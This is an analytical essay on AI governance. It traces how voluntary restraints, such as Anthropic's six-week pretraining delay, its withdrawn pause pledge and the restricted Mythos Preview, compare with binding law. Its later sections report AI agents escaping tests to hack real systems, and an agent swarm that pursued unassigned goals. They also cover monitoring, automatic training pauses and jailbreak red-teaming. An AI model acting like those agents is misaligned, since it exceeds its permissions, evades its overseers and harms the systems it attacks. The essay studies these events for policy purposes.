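# How one-off voluntary safety decisions by AI companies become binding norms, or fail to

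## What separates a one-off safety decision from a binding norm?

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (the degree to which it behaves as its makers intend). No law required the delay, and no incident had prompted it. What would oblige Anthropic, or a rival, to do the same next time?

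A binding norm applies to future cases and exposes a company that breaks it to consequences imposed by someone else. A one-off safety decision covers one company's model for as long as that company sticks to it, and a rival that goes ahead can cancel much of the benefit. As of early December 2026, the few companies building frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, still largely decided for themselves when a model was too dangerous to train or sell. Anthropic's November delay, for example, concerned a single training run, and nobody outside the company had the power to punish it for ending the delay early.

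### From decision to duty

Between a decision of that kind and a legal duty lie several intermediate forms, which run roughly in order of increasing force.

The weakest is the withholding decision itself: a developer's choice, for safety reasons, not to train, release or widely offer a model it could train or release. It settles one case and leaves the next one open. (A moratorium is broader, an agreed or ordered halt to a whole activity, usually until some condition is met.)

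A published policy goes further because it covers cases that have not yet come up. In AI, this is usually a safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework can still leave the developer a lot of discretion. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and describes the goals on the accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It also separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the industry-wide list on its own. Outsiders can still quote the policy back to the company.

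Several firms have a shared practice when they behave alike and come to expect it of one another. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Companies may also be converging in how they release models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as offering some models to chosen partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping altogether. A firm that departs from a shared practice has to explain itself to its staff, its customers and the press, but it has not broken a promise to anyone who could sue.

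A contract gives someone the power to enforce a safety commitment. If an AI company promises a customer or a supplier that it will test a model before release, the other party can take it to court, though outsiders generally cannot. An agreement with a government may have less legal force than an ordinary commercial contract. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", with later legislation left open. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) states that it creates no legally binding rules.

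A legal duty binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it. It may come from a statute, a regulation, the terms of a licence or court decisions. Codification occurs when lawmakers write an existing practice into a statute, regulation, licence or funding condition. GovAI traces part of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to the companies' own safety frameworks. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic says it wants AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

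Lawyers often call rules without legal force soft law, and the accord is a fair example. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) uses the term more broadly. It defines hard law as rules that are legally binding, precisely worded, and subject to interpretation and application by a third party with the authority to do so, such as a court. An arrangement becomes softer if any of these features is weakened. A statute that told developers to "act responsibly" and named no enforcer would therefore be soft in two of the three respects, even though a legislature had passed it. Because an instrument's name is a poor guide to its force, it helps to ask more specific questions.

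### Five tests of how binding a restraint is

1. Who is covered? A restraint may reach one model, one company, the companies that signed something, or every developer above a certain size. Anyone outside it is free to carry on, and may gain by doing so.

2. What triggers it? The best triggers are events that an outsider could recognise. Anthropic's policy contains a fairly exact one for AI that speeds up AI research: the company treats the threshold as met if, among other things, it observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without large contributions from AI, and if automation is a plausible main cause. Even this depends on the company's own estimate of how fast things would otherwise have gone.

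3. Who checks? The possibilities run from the company alone, through an auditor it hires, to a public inspector with a right of entry. One recent addition is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

4. What does a breach cost? The price may be embarrassment, lost recruits, damages, a fine, or an order that stops the model from going on sale. What matters is whether it exceeds what the company would gain by going ahead.

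5. How easily can it be withdrawn? A chief executive can reverse a decision in an afternoon. A contract usually needs the other side's consent, and a statute needs a majority in a legislature.

A restraint can do well on one of these and badly on the rest, so a single label such as "voluntary" or "mandatory" leaves out a lot.

### The November delay put to the tests

The delay was very narrow, applying to one pretraining run at one company. Other research and development continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) reported a model in which the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland's group thinks is slightly too low. Rivals did not take part. Constantin noted that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest jump in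 its Gemini models.

Anthropic delayed pretraining on the basis of its own judgement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei explains that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He gave no measure for that standard, so an outsider could not tell whether another model, at Anthropic or elsewhere, ought to meet it. The end of the delay also depends on Anthropic's judgement, since the company may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but Anthropic had delayed pretraining. If a specialist reporter can mistake what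 was delayed, a rival would struggle to copy the restraint and an inspector would struggle to enforce it.

Anthropic does better on outside checking than on anything else, though with a large reservation about how much the checkers may publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and METR is to publish its risk assessments. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

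That assessment came out before the delay became public and addressed a different question. Readers of StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post therefore had only Amodei's word to rely on. One asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a sham pause announced so publicly would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. That may be true, but it depends on an employee being willing to take the risk. An embedded evaluator could answer the question properly, provided Anthropic allowed the answer to be published.

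Anthropic would have lost some trust if it had breached the commitment, which matters to a company that recruits on its reputation for caution. Starting the run early would not by itself lead to a fine or lawsuit. However, Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks before (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and American securities law penalises listed companies that mislead investors about matters important to the value of their shares. A false account of the delay might therefore expose the company to real liability. Ending the delay in December and admitting it probably would not, so the law does much more to keep the announcement truthful than to enforce the delay.

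Anthropic could end the delay whenever it liked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral", and Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. Formalising them in a company policy would help somewhat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of old goals from its roadmap, so readers can see when the company has completed or altered one. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic does so often. Version 3.1 of its scaling policy took effect 37 days after version 3.0. The changes were small. Anthropic (2026) described them as clarifications, including one to the definition of the threshold for AI research, that left the substance much as it was. But no outsider had to approve them, and none would have had to approve larger ones. The company also plans a policy framework on the pace of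 AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). If that framework includes a rule for Anthropic's own training runs, the next delay could have a written trigger, though Anthropic could later revise it.

By contrast, the federal law that Amodei proposes in the same essay would, in the passages Lifland quotes, require every frontier company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, companies would have to accept embedded evaluators, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Only Congress could repeal the law. The weak point would still be the trigger for blocking a model, since somebody has to decide what "unacceptable" means. Lifland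 supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can use it without contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still crude.

### Force and staying power

How binding a restraint is and how long it lasts are separate questions. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and it had much more legal force than any company policy. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, but legislatures can repeal statutes too, and a rule can lose its effect while it stays on the books. Erosion is the general term for this weakening, whether through exceptions, reinterpretation, non-enforcement or open repeal.

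Customs with no legal force have sometimes done much better. George Washington left office in 1797 after two terms as president of the United States, though the Constitution then allowed any number. Later presidents treated two terms as the limit, and nobody served a third for more than 140 years. The custom held because politicians who challenged it lost support among voters and in their own party. Franklin Roosevelt broke it by winning a third term in 1940, and the Twenty-second Amendment made it law in 1951. The last of the five tests, ease of withdrawal, therefore captures only part of what makes a restraint last. A custom is formally very easy to drop, but people may keep to it for generations if dropping it would hurt them in other ways.

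### Precedent, negligence and the limits of a statute

Washington's retirement is also an example of precedent by example, an earlier decision that others treat as the reference point for their own without being legally bound by it. Amodei has this in mind when he writes of "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Judicial precedent is a court ruling that later courts must or usually do follow. A lower court must normally follow the courts above it, while a ruling from another state or country may persuade without binding. Commentators who call a company's pause a precedent can only mean precedent by example, because a rival that ignores the November delay is not defying a court. The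 delay could enter judicial precedent only if a judge ruled on a case in which it mattered.

The most likely kind of case is a negligence claim. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The injured person must generally show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused the injury. The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects, usually what a reasonable person or firm would have done in the same position. Suppose that most frontier developers delayed training until their weights were secure, but one did not, and a thief stole its model and used it to shut down a hospital. The hospital could point to the other companies' delays as evidence of what reasonable care required. A judge or jury might or might not agree, but the shared practice would have gained some legal weight without any legislature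 acting. However, a negligence claim normally follows the harm and usually leads to compensation, so it does not stop a training run.

A statute can strengthen or weaken this kind of liability. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it followed a stated practice, which gives companies a reason to adopt the practice but removes their reason to do more than it requires. Amodei opposes a safe harbour for AI. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should be liable for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with an AI law should not by itself protect them. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

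Pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law on the same subject, raises a similar choice. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Under a federal ceiling, a state that judged six weeks too short could not require a longer period.

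## What have AI companies held back, and did they keep to it?

The first well-known decision to withhold a modern AI model came in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, withheld the larger ones along with the training data and code, and called this approach an experiment.

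OpenAI loosened the restriction in stages, publishing a bigger version in May and another in August. It also gave selected research groups early access to the larger models to study misuse. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, almost nine months after the announcement, when holding it back protected very little. The company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

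OpenAI had kept to its plan, but the plan covered only GPT-2. When GPT-3 followed in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access over the internet, which was more cautious than releasing them and also brought in revenue.

### Promises about models that did not yet exist

In 2023, companies began to write down in advance when they would hold a model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If the safeguards were not ready, the original text required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic later described the policy as a "public commitment", as quoted by GovAI, to hold back any model that could do catastrophic harm until adequate protection was in place.

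Anthropic says the policy forced it to develop classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, which it needed to meet its ASL-3 standard. But the company also missed a deadline and loosened some requirements. In its first annual review, it admitted to completing one round of tests three days late, and the revised policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

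Other companies interpreted their commitments in ways that weakened them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on the records of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to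 measure. The same month, Google updated its Deep Think system, which more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning benchmark. Google at first told Gallagher that the earlier model's safety evaluations still applied, but later said it had run additional ones.

Gallagher is a critic of the industry, and each company had an argument for its reading. But nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle the dispute before the model shipped, which matters more for the strength of these promises.

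### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in its safety policy for being able to fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

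Version 3.0 also removed the promise to pause. Anthropic writes of its list of industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The measures moved onto this list include a security standard designed to keep states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

The old promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through successive versions of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. According to GovAI, Anthropic began from strong safeguards under the earlier policy and could relax them if competitors did not match them, whereas under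 the policy in place by 2026 it begins from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. These conditions are hard to meet. Amodei wrote in November, in a paragraph reproduced by StanislavKrym, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which leaves little room for a clear lead. The second case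 requires rivals to show one another convincing evidence of safety. Anthropic had dropped most of its obligation to pause, but version 3.1, in April, clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it thought fit.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Finally, Anthropic said that some of the safeguards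 might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added in a passage that Gallagher quotes that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. It should still worry supporters of such promises, because a company that must stop when its own tests reach a certain result has a strong motive to doubt the tests.

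Many outside observers saw a broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that some had concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worth nothing. GovAI was more forgiving. It had already thought a real pause unlikely, and on balance it preferred an honest withdrawal to a pledge that the company would not keep. But it saw a real loss in the withdrawal, because a company that stopped work under its own pledge would have alarmed governments. A report of high risk is much easier to ignore when the company carries on. GovAI also faulted Anthropic for failing to correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

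The dispute returned in November, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised more than $81 billion. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center led the effort and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signatories included both Nobel and Turing prize winners and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading advocate of faster AI development. "Weakened" fairly describes what happened to the promise to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend because Anthropic published both the new policy and a long explanation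 of the change.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after withdrawing the general promise, Anthropic held back a particular model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into software), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times. Mythos Preview could also develop working attacks, in many cases without human guidance.

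Anthropic judged that criminals and hostile states would want these abilities, so it gave the model to defenders first. Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It said it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

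The restriction could therefore be lifted, but Anthropic set no date or measurable standard for doing so. On 2 June, the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

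A week later it released one to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. In its announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some with harmless requests.

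Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months, so the work described in the June expansion notice may have been almost finished, which would help explain how they seemed to go from undeveloped to adequate in seven days. The test results were fairly good. Outsiders invited to attack the system spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any subject, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic wrote that preventing such methods completely was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. That aim is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic could have used it a week earlier to predict whether Fable 5 would pass.

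Anthropic kept its word in the narrow sense that Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Its users could move to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Apart from an interruption that the US government ordered, the restriction on this less guarded version has lasted. The number of users has grown, however, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page from November, the newest version is still limited to vetted organisations, and its prices start at less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. The emergency measure has become a standing system of licences that Anthropic designs and administers.

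### Pauses after the summer's hacking incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of several companies' tests and attacked real computer systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares OpenAI's response with the one Anthropic disclosed at the start of September. After incidents of its own, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its in-house tests, and for several weeks halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

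Both companies stopped only part of their work and used the time to install controls. According to Axios, Anthropic wanted to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments where models train. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back.

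OpenAI went further towards a lasting rule. Its new monitoring tools are meant to alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and training pauses automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. An executive would then not have to order the next halt, although OpenAI could change the setting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted verifiable pacing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

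### The September essay and the November measures

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared that September. In 2023 Amodei had thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones might go wrong. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had worked together towards goals nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

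Amodei's essay did not commit Anthropic to holding anything back, however, and he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to only one of his three steps, admitting embedded evaluators. The other two needed agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Anthropic kept its commitment quickly. Johnson reported that by the end of November, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture had people inside the company alongside METR's team.

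In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed actual restraint. Besides the pretraining delay, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because, in the passage Johnson quotes, its classifiers against misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. The company had also delayed the full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This internal delay matters because an AI company can get much of the benefit of a new model, and run many of the risks, without selling it.

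Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reported that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He suggested that a future law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

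Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates how much these measures would delay AI progress. It models how quickly AI takes over AI research and compares when AI would reach certain milestones with and without a given measure. One milestone is a system that can fully automate AI research, and a later one is a system that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, so they are only rough estimates.

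| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer delay to a single training run gains much less time than the short wait. Lifland points out that Anthropic's other research continues during the pretraining delay, while the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the company applies it to successive models for as long as AI is accelerating its own development. But Anthropic has promised an experiment, which it could end after one model. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

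Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He was considering how far the delay might set Anthropic back, while Lifland was considering how much time it might give everyone else. The more useful work Anthropic can do while pretraining is delayed, the smaller both effects are.

Amodei still considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is close to the promise the company withdrew in February, except that stopping would now depend on what its leaders believe rather than on a test result.

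### How such decisions lapse

The companies kept fairly well to restraints on models they already had. OpenAI released GPT-2 in the stages it had planned, and Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. When each company made its decision, it knew what it would give up and could see how the restraint might end. These restraints tended to end when the company declared that its own condition had been met. Even without that declaration, they were losing their purpose because others were catching up. The Brown graduates matched GPT-2 within six months, and Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within a year.

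Promises about future models fared worse. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, it could not know how much it would lose by pausing in 2026. As the likely loss grew, it first widened the exception to its promise to pause, then withdrew the promise before any model had tested it. xAI kept its limit on dishonest models in its written policy, but still released the first model that exceeded it.

The pretraining delay is short and concerns a model Anthropic was about to train, so the record gives some reason to expect the company to keep to it until January. There is less reason for confidence in the policy framework Anthropic has promised for the same month, because any rule in it about later training runs would resemble the commitment the company gave up in February.

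## Why does one company's restraint spread in some cases and erode in others?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that its competitors would keep going. Companies in that position face a commitment problem. Each might prefer that everyone held back, but none can make a promise that the others have good reason to believe. A hypothetical contest between two firms shows why, and what would have to change for restraint to spread.

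### A game with two firms

Suppose two AI firms have each finished a model that may be dangerous. Each decides whether to hold it back or release it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in the table are made up for illustration and stand for everything a firm cares about, including profit and reputation. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B releases |
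|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 90, 90 | 50, 110 |
| Firm A releases | 110, 50 | 70, 70 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 90 by doing the same and 110 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 50 by holding back and 70 by releasing. Releasing is worth 20 more to A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both release and get 70 each, although they would get 90 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand does not solve it, because each company would gain by promising to hold back and then releasing.

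A penalty can make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, provided a firm that releases is certain to pay more than 20. With a penalty of 25, releasing earns a firm 85 if its rival holds back and 45 if its rival releases, while holding back earns it 90 and 50. If an inspector catches only one breach in ten, the expected cost is a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 200. That is almost twice the most a firm can earn in this game, and a firm that could not pay it in full would be deterred less. Better inspection is often the cheaper remedy. With a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above 40 is enough.

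Firms that play this game repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint without an outside enforcer. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, after which both release in every later period. A firm that releases first gains 20 once (110 instead of 90) and loses 20 in every later period (70 instead of 90). If a payoff of 1 next period is worth *d* to the firm today, those later losses are worth 20(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + ...) today, or 20*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is worthwhile only if this is at least 20, so *d* must be at least one half. Even very patient firms may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to release, both will.

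In AI, *d* may be low even when firms are patient, because the contest might soon be over. A firm that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, but sees an even chance that someone will win the race before then, has a *d* of only 0.45. A belief that AI will soon build its own successors therefore makes cooperation harder just when the risks are growing. *d* is also lower when a firm can break ranks for longer before its rival finds out. Rivals will notice a public release within hours, but a company might hide a training run for months. Other things being equal, rivals should find it easier to agree on limits to release than on limits to training.

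Nobody knows the real payoffs, and they vary from case to case. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen organisations, it could still charge them, so the restriction cost it much less than a full halt would have. Investors are more likely to resist a halt. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard safety policies that became inconvenient. They reasoned that a company needs investors and suppliers of computing power to fund billion-dollar training runs, and that these backers would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Even a company whose founders cared mainly about safety would come under pressure to behave like any other.

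### Asking for a rule

A company that holds back alone gets 50 in the game. If a law then makes its rival hold back too, the company gets 90 and the rival drops from 110 to 90. The company is already holding back, so the law adds little to its burden and removes the rival's advantage. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs, when the rule raises its competitors' costs more. A large AI developer with a testing department, for example, would find mandatory testing easier to afford than a newcomer that had to build one.

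The chemical company DuPont is a well-known example of a firm that came to want a rule. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it would judge the evidence itself. For the next decade it opposed most regulation. It also looked for substitutes, but cut that work back sharply around 1980. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal.

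In 1986, DuPont endorsed international limits. The following year governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont still refused a request from three senators to honour its old promise. Later that month, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning, largely because of CFCs, the company announced it would phase them out altogether.

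James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a chance to sell more profitable substitutes in a market that only regulation could create. American producers also wanted a treaty because they feared that the United States would otherwise restrict CFCs alone, leaving European producers free to carry on. But profit probably does not explain everything. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the timing of the 1988 reversal suggests that the scientific evidence influenced the decision. DuPont also could not be sure of winning the new market, because its British rival ICI was developing the same substitutes.

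Like DuPont in 1986, Anthropic in late 2026 had begun to restrain itself and wanted a law to restrain everyone. Gallagher, though very critical of Anthropic, thinks its original promise to pause failed because the policy's requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". The recovery of the ozone layer suggests that a rule can be good even when a company has a commercial interest in it. But that interest gives lawmakers a reason to check whether the company would find the rule unusually easy to meet.

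### Restraint as a way to keep the law out

Companies may also restrain themselves for the opposite reason, to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this using pollution. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise to demand a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. When companies clean up somewhat in advance, citizens have less to gain from a law. If that gain is too small to justify the trouble and expense of organising, no campaign starts and the companies escape a stricter standard.

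The model implies that companies will do more when citizens can organise more easily, up to the point where preventing a law costs more than it is worth to them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on toxic chemical releases in American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the political threat. Companies cut their releases faster in states with more members. The paper also identifies conditions in which everybody gains, because voluntary action spares both sides an expensive political fight.

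That favourable result depends on companies keeping their side of the bargain after the public loses interest. Pollution-control equipment usually stays on the chimney once a company has paid for it. A safety policy is much easier to undo, so citizens who accept one in place of a law take a bigger risk.

Outsiders can't easily tell which motive drives an AI company. A company that wants to burden its rivals can be expected to lobby for a law at least as strict as its own practice. One that wants to avoid legislation can be expected to oppose it or support a weak version, and to relax its own practice when the threat recedes. Amodei's suggested waiting period for new models is several times longer than the one Anthropic is testing, which fits the first motive better. But the political threat was also growing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) noted that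 the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were increasing. The companies' lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence of their motives than their essays.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides a good test of self-regulation without penalties. In December 1984, gas leaking from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched the Responsible Care programme the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member had to sign up to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and responding to emergencies. But in the programme's early years, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that fell short.

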